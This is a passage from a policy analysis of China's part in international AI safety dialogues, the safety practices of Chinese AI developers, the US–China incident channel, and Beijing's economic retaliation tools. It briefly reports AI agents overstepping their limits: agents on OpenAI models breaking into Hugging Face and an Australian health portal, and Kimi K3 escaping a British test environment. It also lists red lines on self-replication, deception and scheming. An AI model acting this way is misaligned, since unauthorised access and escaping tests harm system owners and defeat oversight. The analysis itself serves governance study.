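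The table uses the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' own account of the first four meetings.

| Meeting | Signatories from Chinese model developers | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, October 2023 | none | Coordinated research and regulation to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Z.ai's chief executive, ByteDance's head of research | A ban on AI that copies or improves itself without human control, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
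| Venice, September 2024 | Z.ai's chief scientist | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, and research on checking both |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | A co-founder of StepFun | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start |

The scientists don't negotiate these texts with governments. In Beijing, they agreed on their red lines on the first day and presented them to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second. The organisers report that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but don't name any of the officials. The scientists held similar meetings with officials and technology executives after agreeing on the Shanghai statement. These meetings give hosts access that a foreign embassy might struggle to arrange, though outsiders can't check what the officials said or whether they did anything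 afterwards.

Most of the Chinese signatories work at universities and research institutes, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some are close to the government. Fu Ying, who signed three of the four statements, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, signed the Shanghai statement. But nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or MiniMax signed any of the four.

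The Safe AI Forum and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement. Its signatories predicted that, within a year, people with very few resources could carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could manage, and warned that biological misuse would soon follow.

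They chose a subject on which Washington and Beijing have similar interests, since neither wants terrorists or criminal gangs to gain such abilities. Their requests were also more specific than before:

- Governments and developers should agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay. They should write these into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".
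- Developers of open-weight models should remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.
- The leading AI countries should build their own capacity to test models for cyber and biological risks.
- The United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate.

The request for delays matters most for Chinese developers that publish weights, since they can't undo a release. Filtering the training data would be a level 4 change. The scientists can't require delays or filtering.

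### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government took a different approach from the IDAIS organisers and asked scientists to agree on research instead of red lines. More than 100 people from 11 countries met there on 26 April 2025 to discuss a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and several existing research agendas. The writers revised it through several rounds of written and spoken comments, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). "Consensus" here means broad agreement among the participants as the writers judged it, since the published process included no vote. The resulting agenda has three areas:

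- **Risk assessment** measures how likely and how severe a harm might be. It includes tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and studies of how much it helps a person who lacks expertise.
- **Development** covers methods for building a system that does what its makers intended and for checking that it does. One example is removing dangerous material from training data.
- **Control** deals with systems already in use, for example by watching what an AI agent does and stopping it if necessary.

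Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. The updated version, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), adds a fourth area, societal resilience, because incidents have become more common. Societal resilience means preparing hospitals, power grids and other systems for attacks and failures that were not prevented.

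Singapore's organisers wanted work that competitors could share without losing much, which the report calls "areas of mutual interest". The report compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information about aviation safety. A crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general, and an AI disaster in one country could similarly damage trust in every developer. The report's examples of such work include levels of risk that should trigger action, standards for managing risk, some test methods, and ways to verify that a company or state is keeping a promise without seeing its secrets.

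The comparison fits some of these better than others. A rule requiring extra safeguards once a model can complete a 32-step attack on a company network reveals almost nothing about how to build such a model. But the prompts and software that got a model through the attack could help a hacker, and might also help a rival build a better coding agent. The report excludes sensitive intellectual property for this reason, but a host still has to decide which tests count as sensitive.

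Singapore attracted a wider range of companies than the IDAIS meetings. Its 2026 contributors included people from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. CAICT, the EU's AI Office and the British, Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes also took part. But nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax was listed.

The two processes also overlap, since all four founders of the International Dialogues sit on Singapore's 14-member steering committee. Both groups recommend filtering the training data of open-weight models, but this is weaker evidence of wide Chinese agreement than it would be if the groups were unconnected.

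### Choices for a host

Whom a host should invite depends on what it wants. A vice-minister can commit the Chinese government to something but will rarely depart from an approved position. A Tsinghua professor can speak more freely and may advise the government, but can't delay a company's release. A middle power that wants to influence how Chinese companies train or release models needs the engineers who run safety tests at those companies, starting with those at the four developers missing from Singapore's list. The companies may have little reason to send them, so offering something useful, such as British test results on their models, might work better than a general invitation.

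A meeting's topic should be narrow enough for the guests to act on. A meeting on how to test an open-weight model for biological risks before release could produce a procedure, rather than the kind of striking statement that can come from discussing whether AI threatens humanity. The 2026 Singapore report suggests several such topics, including "malicious fine-tuning", in which testers retrain a model to be harmful to see how dangerous bad actors could make it.

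Publicity helps a host show results and lets outsiders hold signatories to what they signed, but it also makes officials cautious. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) combine private discussion with a public statement. This seems a good compromise, although the public learns nothing about the disagreements. A host could publish a short list of unresolved points without saying who took which side.

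A host can protect sensitive knowledge by starting with public material and exchanging test results before test methods. It can also hold separate sessions on unreleased models, as Britain did at Bletchley. Participants must still follow export rules on unpublished technology. Huawei has been on the US Entity List since 2019, yet one of its employees contributed to the Singapore report, so being blacklisted need not prevent a company from discussing published research.

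### Legitimacy without obligations

Truss objected more to what an invitation implies than to the risk of leaked secrets. On this view, attending the summit let Beijing appear to be a responsible AI power while it kept using AI for surveillance and accepted no new limits. The Bletchley Declaration supports the point about limits, since it was not binding.

Supporters reply that a host doesn't have to approve of a government to discuss a shared danger with it. Horsfall, in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*, argued that nobody can solve a global problem of this kind without China's agreement. Excluding China would not have created any obligations either. Britain also gained standing from the summit, which *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2023) called something of a coup for Sunak.

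The reply justifies some kinds of invitation but not all. A group photograph of national leaders gives Beijing much more prestige than a technical workshop does, and it isn't obviously better for safety. A host could start by inviting China to working meetings, and invite it to a ministerial one only after it has done something outsiders can check, such as publishing the results of tests on its companies' models.

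Supporters of these talks usually say they bring access, shared vocabulary and contacts. The meetings with officials in Beijing and Shanghai are decent evidence of access. It is harder to credit a host country with the shared vocabulary. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "we must constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Scientists at the dialogues had worried about loss of control since 2023, but Chinese leaders also heard about it from their own experts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the 2025 Shanghai conference, notes that Zheng Nanning warned of the same risk at that conference, after briefing the Politburo on AI in April. Both sources have an interest in the subject, as MIRI, a Californian research institute, campaigns for international limits on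 advanced AI, and Concordia helps to run the Singapore meetings.

Contacts may be the most useful result of these meetings, although they are almost impossible for outsiders to measure. If a Chinese model did something dangerous in a British laboratory, it would help to know whom to call in Beijing or Hangzhou. A host can at least record whether its officials know whom to call, whether those people answer, and whether they stay in touch through a diplomatic dispute.

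### China's own forums

China now starts its own AI diplomacy initiatives, so it no longer needs an invitation to take part. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* in July 2024. A year later, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China released a global action plan, which Geopolitechs has published in English. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai.

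China's texts do cover safety. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls for early-warning and emergency-response systems and says that AI must always remain under human control. It also discusses the threat that frontier AI poses to critical infrastructure, which was the London scientists' main concern three months earlier. But it covers safety alongside education, jobs and economic growth. Many developing countries may prefer that agenda to a summit about distant catastrophes.

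A middle power that attends the Shanghai conference can meet Chinese companies and officials who might not travel to Europe. The scientists behind the International Dialogues did this when they met on its sidelines in 2025. But China chooses the speakers and the agenda, and foreign guests lend legitimacy to its claim to lead. Joining a permanent Chinese-led organisation would be a bigger step, and could cause trouble with Washington if the State Department adopts its draft rule against "duplicative initiatives" for members of Pax Silica. A government could avoid most of these problems by sending technical staff to the conference and waiting to see the organisation's rules before joining.

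### Did the talks lead to the US–China dialogue?

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Scientists had asked for similar measures. In April, the London signatories had singled out the United States and China and said they wanted governments to share information about AI-enabled attacks. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Singapore agenda had recommended similar exchanges.

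The known history of the agreement suggests other causes, however. The two governments negotiated it as part of their trade talks, where their teams discussed AI a few days before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Bessent himself pushed for the incident channel in the preparatory meetings. The agreement also followed a shock in July, when nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks an agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel.

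Washington and Beijing had also talked about AI without a middle power's help. Their officials met to discuss its risks in May 2024, though Switzerland provided the venue, and in November Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial American and Chinese groups have kept up their own talks. The *NTI CACDA Joint Statement 2026* (2026), from an American non-profit and a Chinese arms-control association, called for joint assessments of biological risks, including those involving AI.

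The summits and dialogues may have supplied ideas or trained some of the advisers, but trade diplomacy and the July attack could explain the agreement on their own. A draft that borrowed from the London or Singapore texts, or a negotiator's account of where the idea came from, would be better evidence of whether the summits and dialogues contributed.

Nothing announced so far under the agreement entitles a third country to a warning about a serious incident, even though Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Australia, Britain or Singapore could ask both sides to pass on alerts about incidents that affect them. In return, Britain's AI Security Institute could warn Beijing if another Chinese model escapes a test, as Kimi K3 did. As of 17 November, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain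 Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the U.S.-China channel or what would happen after an alert. Triolo notes that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

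## Whether safety statements change what Chinese developers do

A statement that scientists sign in Venice or Singapore can change a Chinese model only if someone takes the idea to a ministry, a standards committee or a company. The developer then has to write it into its policy, test new models for the danger, and hold a model back if the results are bad. Some Chinese scientists have taken the first step, because they also help write national AI standards. But no Chinese frontier developer is known to have said that it changed or delayed a model because of an international statement, although a remark in a Chinese-language technical report could have gone unnoticed abroad.

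### Who signs and who decides

Four people from Chinese model developers signed the first four International Dialogues statements, but only one of them, Z.ai's chief executive, runs any of the six main developers.

The steering committee for *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) has 14 members, five of them from Chinese institutions: Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. *Singapore Consensus 2026* lists none of the five with a company post. It also notes that all contributors gave their own views, not their employers', so the Alibaba and ByteDance staff who took part didn't commit their companies to anything.

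The signatories have better connections to government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, and that the group's vice-chairs come from state bodies. Two people from CAICT, a government research institute, signed the Shanghai statement. Nobody can count exactly how many signatories advise the government, because Chinese academics often advise ministries without holding a public post.

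Access to officials may not be enough. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that, in both China and the United States, the people with authority lack the skills to evaluate a frontier model, and the people who know most about testing models often lack authority. Most of the Chinese signatories are experts without authority.

### From the dialogues to Chinese standards

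In September 2025, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that it contains new material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a scheme for grading risks that other regulators are supposed to adapt to their own industries.

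Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained the framework in a commentary on the regulator's website. According to China Daily, he believes the main aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The scientists in the dialogue had been asking for such control since 2023. Wang's director sits on the Singapore committee.

The overlap doesn't show where the idea came from. The first version of the framework, released a year earlier, had already mentioned AI escaping human control and helping people obtain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. That version came out six months after the Beijing dialogue, so the dialogue could have influenced it, but both ideas could also have come from American companies' documents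 or from Chinese research. In Geopolitechs' view, academic debate has only a limited influence on Chinese policymaking.

The framework is also not binding, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. The standards are changing quickly, and TC260 published version 3.0 of the framework in September 2026. Other institutions in the system seem to treat loss of control as less urgent than the framework does. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that the risk exists but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely soon. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

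### Which promises the companies kept

In May 2024, Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, which are voluntary pledges to develop a safety framework that sets out how a company will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a safety framework, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. Z.ai still hadn't published its own in June 2026.

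A Chinese industry alliance linked to CAICT issued its own safety commitments in December 2024. Companies renewed them through the China AI Safety and Development Association at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek did not take part. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) presents the association as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

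Yet DeepSeek later published a detailed policy, the December 2026 rules described in the first section, even though it hadn't signed at Seoul and had dropped out of the Chinese commitments. Z.ai signed at Seoul but published no framework for at least two years. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that signing a commitment doesn't reliably predict what a company will do. In the months before DeepSeek published its policy, the company received new money and Beijing proposed export rules, and either could have prompted it.

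### Current practice at five developers

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year. Its latest grades, together with what the companies have done since, give this picture:

| Developer | Published risk framework | Notable practice | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since December 2026 | Internal ethics committee must approve its strongest open models | F |
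| Alibaba | None by June 2026 | Separate safety work by the Qwen team and the group's security team | D- |
| Z.ai | None by June 2026 | Held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks | D- |
| Moonshot | Not assessed | Removed cyberattack data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | none |
| MiniMax | Not assessed | No comparable step known | none |

The three graded companies are weakest at testing for dangerous capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave all three an F for risk assessment, which covers a developer's own tests, experiments on how much a model helps people do harm, and access for outside testers before release. The index does credit Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their instructions or intended values. It also credits Z.ai with some useful preparation for incidents and some protection against threats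 from models it runs internally.

Chinese developers can get outside testing in China. CAICT invited companies to register for a first batch of safety assessments in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Registration is presumably voluntary, and CAICT, as a government institute, is a less independent tester than a university or non-profit would be.

Incident disclosure is harder to assess. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai keeps a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities its model found in 269 open-source projects. The ledger is useful to the people who maintain those projects, but it lists faults in their software, not failures of Z.ai's own models.

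ByteDance, which the index doesn't cover, has reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes work that is mostly finding, generating and cleaning training data, so the department's name alone is weak evidence of how the company handles dangerous capabilities.

### How the index scores companies

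The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the areas they know, deciding for themselves how much each indicator counts. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averages the experts' grades in each area, and then averages the six areas to get the overall score.

| Area | Anthropic | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Mistral |
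|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | F | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C- | C- | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | D- | D- | F | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | F | D- | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | D | D | D- | D- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | F (0.33) |

The Chinese companies score best on current harms, the area that relies most on tests of the models themselves, and Z.ai and Alibaba both beat Meta there. The Chinese companies score much worse where reviewers depend on published documents, which is the main reason to question whether the index treats them fairly. A developer that tests its models and reports privately to a Chinese regulator can look the same as one that doesn't test at all. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

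Companies also score higher on some indicators if they take part in foreign schemes. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators measure whether a company reports to a G7 process, signed the EU code of practice, made the Seoul commitments, answered the institute's survey, or endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. China isn't in the G7, and only one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in China. To reduce the bias against Chinese companies, the institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each area.

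But bias in that one area can't explain the low scores. If Alibaba had matched Anthropic's grade for information sharing, its overall score would have risen by about 0.4 (2.3 grade points divided by six areas), from 0.87 to about 1.25, still well behind Google DeepMind's 2.01. Nationality isn't decisive either, since France's Mistral came last and America's xAI also failed. Reviewers gave Chinese companies some credit for the rules they live under, saying that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation. But they called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

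The index is a poor test of whether the dialogues had influence, because some of the same people are involved in both. Stuart Russell and Tegan Maharaj, who review the index, sit on Singapore's steering committee with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. A company that adopted the dialogues' ideas would probably get a better grade, but a low grade doesn't prove that a company's models are unsafe. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's new policy.

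Concordia AI tests the models directly, and its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, over one year, the highest risk score for any model rose 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed at low risk. Risk scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models peaked early and then fell in some areas, including cyberattacks, so Chinese developers can improve their safeguards without publishing a framework.

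Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter of 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold. These trends include American models, so we can't tell from them what Chinese companies did. But if the dialogues had strongly shaped practice, one would expect safety against loss of control in particular to have improved.

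### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done much of what the dialogues ask of developers. In July 2025 the state-backed laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, and AI Frontiers notes that they also released test results. The laboratory tested recent models for seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
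- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems.

A yellow line gives early warning of a danger, and a red line marks the point where the risk becomes intolerable. A model below the yellow line can go into routine use with monitoring. If a model falls between the two lines, its developer should strengthen the safeguards and limit who can use it. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, release or both. None of the tested models crossed a red line.

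Several of the dangers, including self-replication, deception and cyberattacks, match the red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024. Zhou Bowen's place on the Singapore committee makes a connection likely. But the laboratory doesn't decide when DeepSeek or Alibaba releases a model. The laboratory's tests show that Chinese researchers can check for these dangers, so a developer can't easily claim that the methods are unavailable in China. If a developer adopted the same seven tests, or promised to stop at the same red lines, that would be good evidence that the dialogues' ideas had reached a company.

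### Regulation, customers and reputation

Chinese regulators put most of their effort into controlling content. *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the internet regulator has checked models by asking them about politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping. Huawei and Zhejiang University trained a version of DeepSeek's R1 to meet such rules, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement. They reported that it blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of harmful request and performed within 1 percent of the original on tests of knowledge and mathematics. When a rule is binding, Chinese engineers can evidently change a model with little loss of ability.

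Regulators have also passed binding rules on AI companions, including a ban on AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Chinese law requires much less of developers on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains that the new AI article in China's Cybersecurity Law calls for better risk monitoring but creates no binding duties for developers.

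The companies' behaviour mostly fits these priorities. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as research they would choose to do. Regulation therefore explains their content filters well, and also why most of them publish so little about biological weapons or loss of control.

Several people who spoke to Asia Society said American chip restrictions leave too little computing power for safety tests. Chinese companies have an interest in making this argument, and the computing power looks too cheap to support it. Running one of the British institute's long simulated attacks with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost little more than a dollar. Skilled testers and private test environments cost far more, but chip controls don't restrict those.

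Customers and investors may also influence what developers do, though they don't all want the same thing. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that Moonshot's researchers favoured open models while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue of closed ones. If Moonshot withheld a model's weights, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did so for safety or commercial reasons.

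### Why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's cyber abilities. It restricted the most sensitive functions to approved security companies. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as the public reason for such a delay.

This is the closest match to the delays that the London signatories had called for in April. It also counts as a level 4 effect, though a very small one. But Z.ai gave its own reason and is not known to have mentioned the London statement, and at least three other explanations fit:

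- The Chinese government had raised the subject first. In July, OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reported that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign downloads of weights.
- An American competitor had shown how to do it. In April, Anthropic had given its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, and Z.ai's programme for approved partners looks similar.
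- Z.ai stood to gain income. Until the weights were public, customers for GLM-5.3 had to buy from Z.ai or a company it had licensed.

One weakness of the government explanation is that Z.ai had little reason to expect officials to block GLM-5.3. Webster concludes that they didn't see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That could change, as the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that China may introduce different rules for different levels of risk. Anthropic's example best explains the form of the delay, because Z.ai also gave defenders early access and restricted access for everyone else.

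The delay probably gave defenders some time to fix their software, but it didn't make the model safe. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified the model once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged the model's safeguards weak, though they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

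### How Moonshot changed its training data

Moonshot made a deeper change, saying in October that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the safety measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody outside the company has verified these results. K3.1 Pro still had stronger offensive cyber skills than its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of this ability but didn't reverse it.

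If the figures are accurate, this is a level 4 change made with a method the dialogues recommend. However, Moonshot filtered out cyber data, while the London scientists had asked for biological data to be removed. Moonshot announced the change a week after the commerce ministry proposed its ban on exporting AI tools for cyberattacks.

A week is too short to filter the data, train a large model and compare it with an unfiltered version, so Moonshot must have started before the ministry published its proposal. It may have heard about the plan early, but the report on the July consultations didn't name it. Moonshot also had its own reasons to act, including its planned listing and the publicity after Kimi K3 broke out of a British test environment. The export proposal therefore explains the timing of the announcement better than it explains the decision to filter the data.

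Moonshot's and DeepSeek's rules also differ from the agreed triggers for tests and delays that the London scientists proposed. Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and DeepSeek compares each new model with the best existing ones. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a cyber test and DeepSeek's committee approves one that scores 65. A later model that scores 64 then needs only DeepSeek's ordinary safety tests, even though it is more dangerous than anything openly available before that approval. With a fixed trigger at 62, both models would have needed extra tests.

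## Preparing for Chinese economic retaliation

Beijing can punish a government that restricts DeepSeek or Moonshot by holding back minerals that foreign factories need, closing parts of its market, or making trouble for foreign companies in China. The risk varies widely between measures. Banning an app from officials' phones has so far brought complaints, while the Dutch government's seizure of control at a Chinese-owned chipmaker led to chip shortages at car factories.

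### Beijing's tools

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Officials approve or refuse shipments of listed goods | Rare earths for Japan, 2026 |
| Entity lists | Named foreign buyers lose access to controlled goods or face stricter checks | 80 Japanese entities, 2026 |
| Import bans | Customs stops a product, often on safety grounds | Japanese seafood, 2025 |
| Travel warnings and boycotts | Officials or state media discourage trips or purchases | Visits to Japan, 2025 |
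| Investigations | Police or regulators open cases against a company or its staff | Two employees of the Fuji Electric group, detained in May 2026 |
| Blocking rules | A company that obeys certain foreign sanctions risks legal action in China | A danger for ASML, according to IO+, if it stops servicing Chinese machines |

Beijing often uses several forms of retaliation at once. Before it turned to mineral export controls against Japan, it had already tried diplomatic protests, a halt to tourism, a seafood ban and patrols at sea, according to Geopolitechs' *China Plans to Reimpose Rare Earth Export Controls on Japan*.

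Minerals are probably China's strongest tool for retaliation. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, engine coatings and chipmaking equipment. China mines almost two-thirds of the world's supply and refines 92 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *Japan to test rare earth mining 6km underwater in February 2027* (2026). The refining share matters more, because a magnet maker can't use Australian ore until somebody refines it. China also produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips, but only 36 percent of the world's mined antimony (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026).

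### How a licence can stall without a sanction

Exporters need a licence to ship any of the roughly 1,100 dual-use items on China's control list, whatever the destination country. For a buyer on the watch list, such as the carmaker Subaru, the exporter can't use a general licence that covers many shipments. It must apply each time with a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods have no military use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce adopted export control concern list including 20 Japanese entities*. Officials can then ask for more documents or inspect the site. Anli Partners, a Chinese law firm, advises companies to allow ample time in its *Compliance For Exports Of Dual-Use Items To Japan* (2026).

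Chinese officials can stop a shipment by leaving the export application undecided instead of refusing it. In December 2025 a commerce ministry spokesman said that China had "consistently approved compliant export applications" for civilian use (Wang, 2025, *Ministry: Rare earth export applications approved*). Since the ministry decides which applications are compliant, the claim is almost impossible to disprove.

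Customs data are a better guide than official assurances to which exports China is restricting. When China tightened its rules for Japan in January 2026, a Chinese spokesman promised that "civilian users will not be affected", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. But China then recorded no exports of dysprosium or terbium to Japan for months, while its exports of germanium and graphite hardly changed, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. All four are under tightened controls, so ordinary paperwork doesn't explain the difference.

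Some of the drop may come from nervous exporters. Anli Partners notes that companies unsure whether a product is controlled sometimes treat everything as controlled. A trader in Guangdong who fears a penalty may stop selling to Japan without any instruction from Beijing.

### The 2024 warning to Japan over chip equipment

In September 2024, *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) reported that Chinese officials had threatened to retaliate if Japan further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for Chinese chipmakers, as Washington was pressing it to do. Toyota privately told Japanese officials that Beijing might cut off minerals needed to make cars, according to Dawn's *China warns Japan of retaliation over potential new chip curbs*. Semafor's *China threatens to sanction Japan over chip sale restrictions*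 puts the car industry at almost 3 percent of Japan's GDP.

China's foreign ministry did not confirm the threat, though it repeated its opposition to disrupting supply chains. Beijing isn't known to have carried the threat out. Japan kept its existing controls and may have been slower to add new ones, but the reports don't establish that. Beijing lost nothing by making the threat, and the threat gave Japan's biggest carmaker a reason to lobby against chip controls.

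On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its first rule on DUV machines, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. The requirement applied to buyers in every country, and Beijing cited national security, so the timing is the main evidence that China was retaliating for the Dutch and Japanese controls.

### Nexperia

The Dutch company Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics, and China's Wingtech has owned it since 2019. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over the company to stop it from moving operations to China, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. It also accused Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, of a conflict of interest and of trying to dismiss three non-Chinese board members, as Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder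 to court over alleged $2B damages* reports.

China responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in Dongguan, and carmakers ran short. In November 2025 the Dutch government suspended its order after talks with Beijing, China eased the block, and the shortage receded.

The company itself hasn't recovered. Its Dutch and Chinese halves now work against each other, and the lawsuits give some idea of the damage:

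- Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries in Amsterdam for $2 billion.
- Wingtech is suing Nexperia entities and managers in China for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and a Chinese court has frozen assets worth 2.14 billion yuan, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026).
- Wingtech also wants $8 billion from the Dutch government, though Cybernews reports that legal experts think it very unlikely to get that much.

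Wingtech has suffered too. Its shares lost more than 70 percent of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), though the dispute may not have caused the entire drop.

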